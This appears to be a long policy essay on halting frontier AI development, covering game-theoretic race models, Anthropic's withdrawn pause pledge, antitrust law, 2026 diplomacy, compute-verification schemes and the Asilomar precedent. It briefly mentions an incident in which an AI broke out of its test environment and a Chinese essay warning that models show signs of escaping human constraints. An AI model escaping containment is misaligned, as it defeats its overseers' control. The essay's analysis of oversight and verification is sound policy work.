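A state should match its rival's pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times (0.1949/0.1226) as bad as winning would be good.

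If the rival races, the payoffs are

Pause: 0.1824 − 0.1226C

Race: 0.425 − 0.15C

and pausing is better only when C exceeds 0.2426/0.0274, or about 8.9. (One intermediate line in the paper's derivation appears to have a sign error, but its final formula gives the same answer.) The bar is so much higher because the rival will probably win anyway, with its own 15% risk. Pausing alone cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, and gives up most of the chance of winning.

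| What the two states do | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 4 | Payoff if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| This state pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

With C = 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but if both race, each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. With C = 4, it is a trust game, which they call Trust. With C = 10, a state should pause even if its rival doesn't, and they call this world Safe Harmony.

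The last world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice (Δ = 0.2). When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, because it will probably win without taking risks. The follower should race, because taking risks is its best chance of catching up.

### How much trust a pause needs

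In the Trust world, a state has to guess what its rival will do. With C = 4, pausing is the better choice if the state thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will pause too. With C = 2, that chance must be at least 79%. Governments that consider the danger only moderately worse than losing would therefore need strong evidence that their rivals were complying, while more frightened governments could manage with less. Whether inspectors could supply that evidence is a separate question.

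The thresholds also depend on how much the loser would lose and how far luck decides the race.

| Assumptions, for level states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes a pause easier because competitors have less to fear from losing. Governments could therefore negotiate about sharing the benefits of advanced AI as well as about the pause itself. If each believed the other's promise to share, W would fall. More uncertainty also helps because cutting corners then improves the chance of winning by less. With σ = 0.2, racing against a state that has paused raises that chance to 68% instead of 82%.

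### What the model assumes

In the model, somebody always wins, even if both states pause, and a winner that paused never loses control. The model therefore assumes that a pause solves the whole safety problem, which is the paper's most generous assumption. If developers who paused still faced a 5% risk, the threshold for matching a rival's pause would rise from 1.6 to about 2.0. If developers learned nothing during a pause, there would be no reason to pause.

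The model also assumes that a state gains speed only in proportion to the safety it gives up. A government might instead believe that racing gains much speed at very little risk. If it put the risk at 1% and expected the same 82% chance of beating a rival that had paused, it would pause too only if C were above about 38.

This matters more than anything else in the model. Human extinction is surely more than nine times as bad for a country as supremacy is good, so on these figures a government that believed in a 15% chance of extinction should stop even if its rival carried on. No government has stopped, and the simplest explanation is that none believes the 15% figure. Roussel and colleagues took it from surveys of AI researchers, whose opinions vary widely.

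The paper acknowledges several other simplifications in its model. Real states choose repeatedly, so they could try a short pause and extend it if the rival complied. There may be more than two serious competitors, which the paper says would probably make a pause harder. Leaders who face an election within four years may not pursue their country's long-term interest. The model also leaves out the option that supporters of pacing want, which is to continue more slowly with more safety work. The paper suggests that this option might be rational only in a narrow range of circumstances.

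Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and one of them, Anthony Aguirre, is its president. The algebra is easy to check and the final formulas are right, so their connection to the institute matters mainly in judging the paper's assumptions and its claim that governments increasingly fear losing control. The evidence for that claim includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

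The model shows that competition alone doesn't make restraint irrational. Anyone who says that rivals would never stop is also making a claim about how dangerous those rivals think AI is.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies have a weaker reason to stop than states do, because a company's owners get the profits from racing while everyone shares the risk. The best test so far of whether a company would stop is a promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in 2026.

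Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, originally required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety measures fell behind. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the protections needed to keep the risk acceptable.

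The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

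The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is greatest for the most dangerous models. One threshold in its policy is the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer who reaches it make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe by themselves or help even a powerful state to cause one. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough logs of its AI development and published risk reports, but it doesn't promise to meet the recommendation. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company may be close to this threshold, although METR used a different period for comparison.

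According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company has that freedom, which is much weaker than a duty to pause.

The episode is good evidence that a company's promise to stop on its own won't survive serious competition. Anthropic withdrew its promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice, since by its own account the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A joint promise might hold up better. Anthropic's new policy includes commitments that apply if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. A player in a trust game would behave the same way, and the policy fits the company's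 statement in June that it would expect to join a verified pause. But if every company waits until it is confident about the others, none will go first.

In November, Anthropic took a small first step that a company wouldn't take in a strict prisoner's dilemma. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its 14-day wait without any matching promise from a rival. Its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. The Straits Times reports that the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

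A careful company may also find it easier to recruit, which is part of the race to the top that Amodei describes. This advantage may make up for a delay of a few weeks, but it seems very unlikely to make up for a year's delay when the leading American companies are only a few months apart.

### Why a joint pause might be illegal

Even companies that trusted one another completely would still have a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree to stop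 developing and releasing products.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failure still holds back another's products. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. The terms that would make it work, such as duties to notify the others and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

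Arguing that a pause is for safety may not protect companies from antitrust law. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a global catastrophe, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

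On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers want to represent paying customers nationwide. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Publicly agreeing with Amodei's essay is very different from making a binding deal, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made one. But if customers can sue over leaders' public agreement on the need to slow down, company lawyers will be nervous about letting those leaders settle the details in private.

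The fear may have limited cooperation before then. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests in an earlier Lawfare article that they may have been worried about regulators.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to allow them. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration replied, as the headline indicates, that the companies wanted to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies asking for both more regulation and an exemption were sincere. Senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to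 add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

David Sacks says that AI leaders who don't want to build superintelligence can simply agree among themselves not to. The administration's position is awkward for him, because that is the kind of agreement most likely to be illegal.

Critics of the industry don't want an exemption either. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted a group of competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Most thought existing law was adequate, but many wanted official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. The department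 and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry in February into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a voluntary pause, the kind companies could arrange fastest, because an agreement to stop could be treated as a conspiracy. A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold would remove most of this obstacle, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Competition law would therefore hardly hinder a ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose, or the pacing law Amodei outlined in November.

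### Diplomacy in 2026

The Sherman Act doesn't restrict dealings between governments, which talked about AI a good deal in the autumn of 2026. The incident hotline that the White House and China agreed on during a state visit in September doesn't restrain anyone, but it could change what each side believes. If Chinese officials heard promptly about an accident like the one in July, and American officials heard about Chinese ones, both might take the danger more seriously. But a report that an AI has broken out of its test environment also shows how capable the AI is, and, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model illustrates, a government that learns its rival is close behind may speed up.

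In November *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

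A country in second place gains if the leader slows down, so sceptics can fairly discount its warnings about danger at international summits. They have less reason to discount an essay in a journal that the Party writes largely for its own officials, who might take it as grounds for restraining Chinese companies. However, the essay is not a policy, and China has not offered to stop training any model.

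Other governments have gone further in their public statements. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a week in September when 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 November Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

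The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is the closest governments and companies have come to a joint commitment. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. They could keep all these promises without slowing down. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the call would have required little of them, which is a bad sign for anything stricter.

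None of these steps required a state to give up anything valuable, so they can't show whether one would keep a promise to halt. They do show who is reluctant. In the Subversion world, the follower is the problem because it has the most to gain from cutting corners, but in 2026 the leading country's government was the one most openly opposed to restraint. Trump's fear of losing the lead explains why he wouldn't stop alone, but not why he rejected international schemes that might bind China too. His remarks about a "hoax" suggest that he put the risk far below 15%, and a government that thinks so has little reason to pause even with a rival it trusts.

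If Washington changed its mind, the harder problem would be the incentives of the follower, China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answers worries about China by saying the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while seeking an agreement with Beijing. In the model these aims conflict, because chip controls make it safer for the United States to pause but give China less reason to join. As the gap grows from nothing to the point where the leader would win 88% of the time, the value of C at which the follower should match a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6.

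## Whether a halt could be verified while the technology spreads

A government that is willing to stop if its rival stops needs a way to tell whether the rival has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as anything that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Inspectors need only be likely enough to catch a dangerous violation while there is still time to respond. A writer in Lawfare thinks this is possible for AI but "not trivial", because of the industry's size, the technology's complexity and the state of world politics.

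### What inspectors can and cannot see

A developer needs chips, data, algorithms and skilled people to make a frontier model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check.

Large collections of chips are hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit of computing power, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat. A country could bury the power lines, but Scher and colleagues point out that satellites would detect the digging. They suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a secret data centre.

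Smaller clusters are harder to find but also much slower. On Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, an H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. N chips would therefore finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the largest their draft treaty would allow, in 10²⁴/(N × 10¹⁵) seconds. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take the same chips 100 times as long.

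| H100s in one place | Power for the chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Very difficult |

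With present methods, training a model beyond the frontier would require a site that foreign intelligence services could probably find. But the treaty's limit is much lower, and a violator with 1,000 chips could exceed it in under two weeks, possibly without being detected.

Governments could also count new chips as they leave the factory. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only two or three of its plants can make the kind used in most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the special memory those chips need. But China is building its own supply chain, so watching TSMC would not be enough.

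Outsiders can tell from a data center's high electricity bill that its chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Better training methods are even harder to detect, since a researcher can invent one on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips.

### How the draft agreement would work

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is meant to cover all of this. A council, initially just the United States and China, would govern it, and a technical body would run the inspections. Other countries would join because non-members mostly could not buy AI chips.

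Besides banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the agreement forbids using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. The second limit is meant for the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded the first by mid-2025. Nobody can recall the open-weight ones, but a country can still try to stop people from improving them much. Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer must show inspectors its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.

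Each country then has 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Governments must list the chips' locations and serial numbers, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, because otherwise a country could report chips as scrap and repair them in secret.

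This deadline looks too short. Under Scher and colleagues' own timetable, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest only after two years. The delay matters less than it seems because most chips are in the large clusters, but even an honest country could not be sure that it was complying during those two years.

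Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Inside the data centres, they use cameras, measure power and network use, and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results match. They can also replace fast network cables with slow ones. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so chips on slow cables can still serve customers but can't easily train models. If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the owner must switch those chips off.

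The research limits are the most intrusive part of the agreement. They restrict work on better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training across many small sites. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Officials might notice if a famous researcher disappeared from public life, but they would be much less likely to notice a few unknown researchers with a good idea.

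If a country suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, while other countries watch the site and search vehicles that leave. A day is too short to remove 10,000 chips unseen, although it is plenty of time to delete files. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

A serious weakness of the agreement is that its council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The United States and China, the two countries that most need to check on each other, could therefore each veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look very suspicious, and both countries could still rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, since the agreement offers whistleblowers asylum.

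A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members can sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, and other members promise not to retaliate. A country can leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters.

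These threats might work against a small country, but they are hard to believe against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and would sit on the council that judges the violation. If one of them cheated, the other would more likely end the pause and resume its own development. The pause would therefore hold only if each country could detect the other's cheating early enough for resuming to do any good.

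### Checking the chips without reading the secrets

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more cautious. It concludes that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that governments could do so after about five years of serious effort.

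The two conclusions are compatible, because the draft agreement lets inspectors order chips to be switched off. Inspectors need little technology to confirm that a chip has no power, but far more to confirm that a running chip is obeying a complicated rule, especially when its owner has military or commercial secrets on it. A halt could therefore be verifiable early on if countries were willing to switch off many of their chips, and could become less disruptive as verification technology improved.

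Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard for themselves. They assumed that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty has to cover even that work. Their proposed solution has three steps:

1. As a data centre works, trusted hardware produces a "cryptographic commitment", a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the code and data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the string, but if the owner later changes the data, the fingerprint will no longer match.
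2. The owner later sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Software there checks them against the fingerprint.
3. The software tests whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the fingerprints. Otherwise, engineers could attach separate devices to the network to record all the traffic. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months to design and install, because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing and both countries could help make them. Building new monitoring features into AI chips would take years, and neither side could easily prove to the other that the chips had no hidden functions.

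Neither approach is ready. Researchers still need to find out whether the existing security features would survive an attack by a capable government, and how much it would cost to monitor whole networks. Both approaches also check only the chips that inspectors know about, so they could not rule out violations at an undeclared data centre.

A halt to training may no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues wrote that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little because the models of the time did not seem able to speed up AI research much, but the models of 2026 can. If a laboratory can keep running them during a halt, inspectors have to know what it is using them for, which means reading the kind of information companies guard most closely.

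### How fast the technology spreads

Any estimate of what inspectors can find goes out of date as the technology spreads. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. At that rate it falls tenfold in

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

so a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,000 in two years, and a cluster that intelligence services can probably find would become one that they might miss.

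The same trend would undermine the draft agreement's exemption for small clusters. The agreement exempts sixteen H100s because they need two years to do 10²⁴ operations.

| Years of continued progress | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

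Shortly after the fourth year, the run would also need fewer than 10²² operations, and developers would no longer have to report it. This is Scher and colleagues' main reason for restricting research. They add that progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, and another advance like that could come without warning. The threefold figure also predates the recent use of AI to speed up AI research, so the current rate may be higher.

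Followers also learn from leaders. Estimates from Scher and colleagues and from David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Because Chinese developers publish some of the strongest open-weight models, those estimates also give a rough idea of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. During a halt, anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could build on it instead of starting from nothing.

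Smuggling gives a secret project hardware that appears in no sales record. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a tenfold range that mostly reflects how little is known. Even if the lowest figure is right, a government that gathered 1% of those chips (1,000) in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would require all 100,000 chips and a 70-megawatt power supply that satellites could see.

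A developer might get around that by training across many sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s would contain about 1,000 chips and cost around $32 million. This would be illegal, because the draft agreement counts clusters that work together as a single cluster, but each site would use no more power than a small business. Training this way is difficult because ordinary internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. If researchers overcome that problem, as Harack and colleagues assume they will, inspectors will have to look for small sites as well as large ones.

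Home computers are less of a worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100, because communication delays between them and a lack of memory waste much of their computing power. But Harack and colleagues warn that the best gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting gaming processors would make an agreement easier to carry out, but would leave a gap that grows as developers need less computing power.

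### Plan A and the response window

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, published *AI 2040*, which recommends a long verified slowdown. Under this "Plan A", American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One co-author, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

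In the scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is as good as top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, all training takes place in audited clusters, and research is public.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long such a pause could last. Gan focuses on the response window, the time a country has to act after its rival begins a secret advance. If the window is too short, even good inspectors will discover the cheating too late.

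**Catching up.** The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower gains 16.7 units a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn as it catches up. It gains only about 10 units a month when the gap is down to 50, and little more than 3.4 near the end, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

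In general, if the gap is G, the follower's own research adds a units a month, and it copies a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, the time it needs is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The 12-month figure is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Gan then worked backwards to find what share of the follower's initial progress must come from copying, and got 81% in the full model. Nobody has measured this share. If the follower did all its own research, it would catch up in six months.

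Neither side's AI improves during an honest pause, but both keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips and closes the same gap faster. Closing it takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. After two years, the leader would appear just as far ahead as before but would have less than half the time to respond.

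**Making cheating unattractive.** Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it gets away with a secret advance, and 0.6 if it stays paused while its rival advances. If a country catches its rival in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0.

Suppose that monitoring detects a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, and that the response window is w months. The chance of missing the advance is e^(−mw). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

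2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. A shorter window therefore calls for more monitoring. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, and the window must be at least

0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
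|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause, and both countries would prefer the race, which has a payoff of 1.0.

The date moves a long way when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

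| Change | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| It takes two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never worth starting |

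With half-price monitoring, the pause does not fail at month 31.8, because too little of the 36-month pause Gan assumes is left for a cheat to catch up before the planned restart. Joint safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so worth more to both countries.

### How far to trust the dates

The idea behind the model is sound, because if chips accumulate during a pause, each side can break out of it faster, whatever the payoffs are. But the model's dates depend on assumed numbers. Gan states that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. "Month 18.9" is the result of a worked example, so a negotiator shouldn't plan around it.

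A pause is fragile because it can fail when the risk from a race is either too high or too low. In the main example, Gan gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's assumptions imply about 80%, which can make a pause harder to keep. A leader that thinks a race is 80% likely to end in catastrophe won't want to start one just because it has caught its rival cheating. The rival knows this and has less reason to be honest. With these figures, a pause is worth keeping only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4. In a milder case, with a 28% risk from racing, the pause lasts a few days because there is too little to gain from stopping.

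The level of monitoring that just deters cheating would also give inspectors only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time. That is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but few leaders would tell their citizens that a rival could probably cheat without being caught. Catching 90% of secret advances within 12 months would require m to be ln(10)/12, or about 0.19. Monitoring at that level would cost 5.2, over three times what each country gains from the pause, so the pause would not be worth starting unless monitoring were less than a third as expensive.

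But Gan may exaggerate the danger of being overtaken. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, yet the leader still reaches the most advanced level first because it has far more computing power when it restarts. Cheating is decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead, which might include disabling the leader's data centres with a cyberattack.

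The model doesn't quite match Plan A either. Its pause starts at a less advanced stage, when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research, and lasts three years instead of five. The model's timeline would still be a problem for a five-year pause, because a longer planned pause gives a cheat more time to catch up.

### Which halts could be checked, and for how long

A halt on the largest training runs would be the easiest to verify, because the sites are visible, only a few factories make the chips, and inspectors could begin as soon as governments let them in.

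| What stops | How others could check | When they could start |
|---|---|---|
| Training at the current frontier | Satellites, power and sales records, inspectors | Soon, with access to the sites |
| All work in large AI data centres | Inspectors confirm that the chips are off | Soon, but users lose their AI services |
| Training, while existing models keep running | Slow network cables at first, cryptographic records later | Partly now, more reliably after several years' work |
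| Use of existing models for AI research | Detailed records of what the models do | Uncertain even with better technology |
| Research into better algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | Now, but never reliably |

A halt to frontier training could probably be verified for about two years. After that, better algorithms might make such a run possible on a cluster of 1,000 chips. This estimate depends on algorithms continuing to improve threefold each year during the halt. Progress should slow if the leading laboratories stopped their research, but it wouldn't stop while universities, companies outside the agreement and AI models kept finding improvements.

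Governments could lengthen this time most directly by limiting the supply of chips. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because computing power grows. The draft agreement would let its council cap annual chip production, and inspectors could check compliance at a few factories. A cap would also reduce the overhang at the end of the pause. The cap would be expensive for chipmakers, and China would have to open its factories to inspection, but it would work even if nobody could verify what researchers were thinking about.

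Slower copying would also help. Gan calculates that halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would add almost three months to the initial 12. Plan A's open research would make copying easier, because a secret project could read anything made public. The draft agreement forbids publishing prohibited research, which makes copying harder but also makes it harder for outsiders to see what a laboratory is doing.

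Governments can prepare to verify a halt before they agree to one. They could develop network monitors, practise inspecting each other's data centres, and start recording where new chips go. Harack and colleagues also advise them to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that letting inspectors in later would reveal less. All of this would make monitoring cheaper, and in Gan's example, whether a pause lasts most of three years or never begins depends on the cost of monitoring.

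## What earlier halts of technologies show

No government has halted AI development yet, so the best evidence about how a halt might go comes from other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is a more careful version of the common saying that nobody can stop a technology once it has begun. As Sandberg explains in *Differential Technology Development*, it holds that unless research and development effectively cease, people will obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. But that may take a very long time, so a halt could last for decades even if Bostrom is right. Charles Babbage was planning mechanical calculators in the 1820s, and engineers did not finish most of one until 1991.

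### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms. Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 another biologist warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and Mertz dropped the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

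In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics they did not already resist, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The pause lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under strict rules.

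Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the recombinant DNA moratorium was "universally observed", even though nobody inspected the laboratories. The size and finances of the field probably helped. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes molecular biologists as a largely self-regulating network that depended on public money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar rules into guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its funding. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

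The scientists did not wait for proof of safety. Berg admits they had "few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgment". They matched precautions to their best guess about each experiment's danger, kept a few experiments banned, and relaxed many rules as they learned more. Biologists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented harm to public health. If Berg's colleagues had insisted on proof, the pause might have lasted for years, since much of the reassuring evidence came from doing the experiments.

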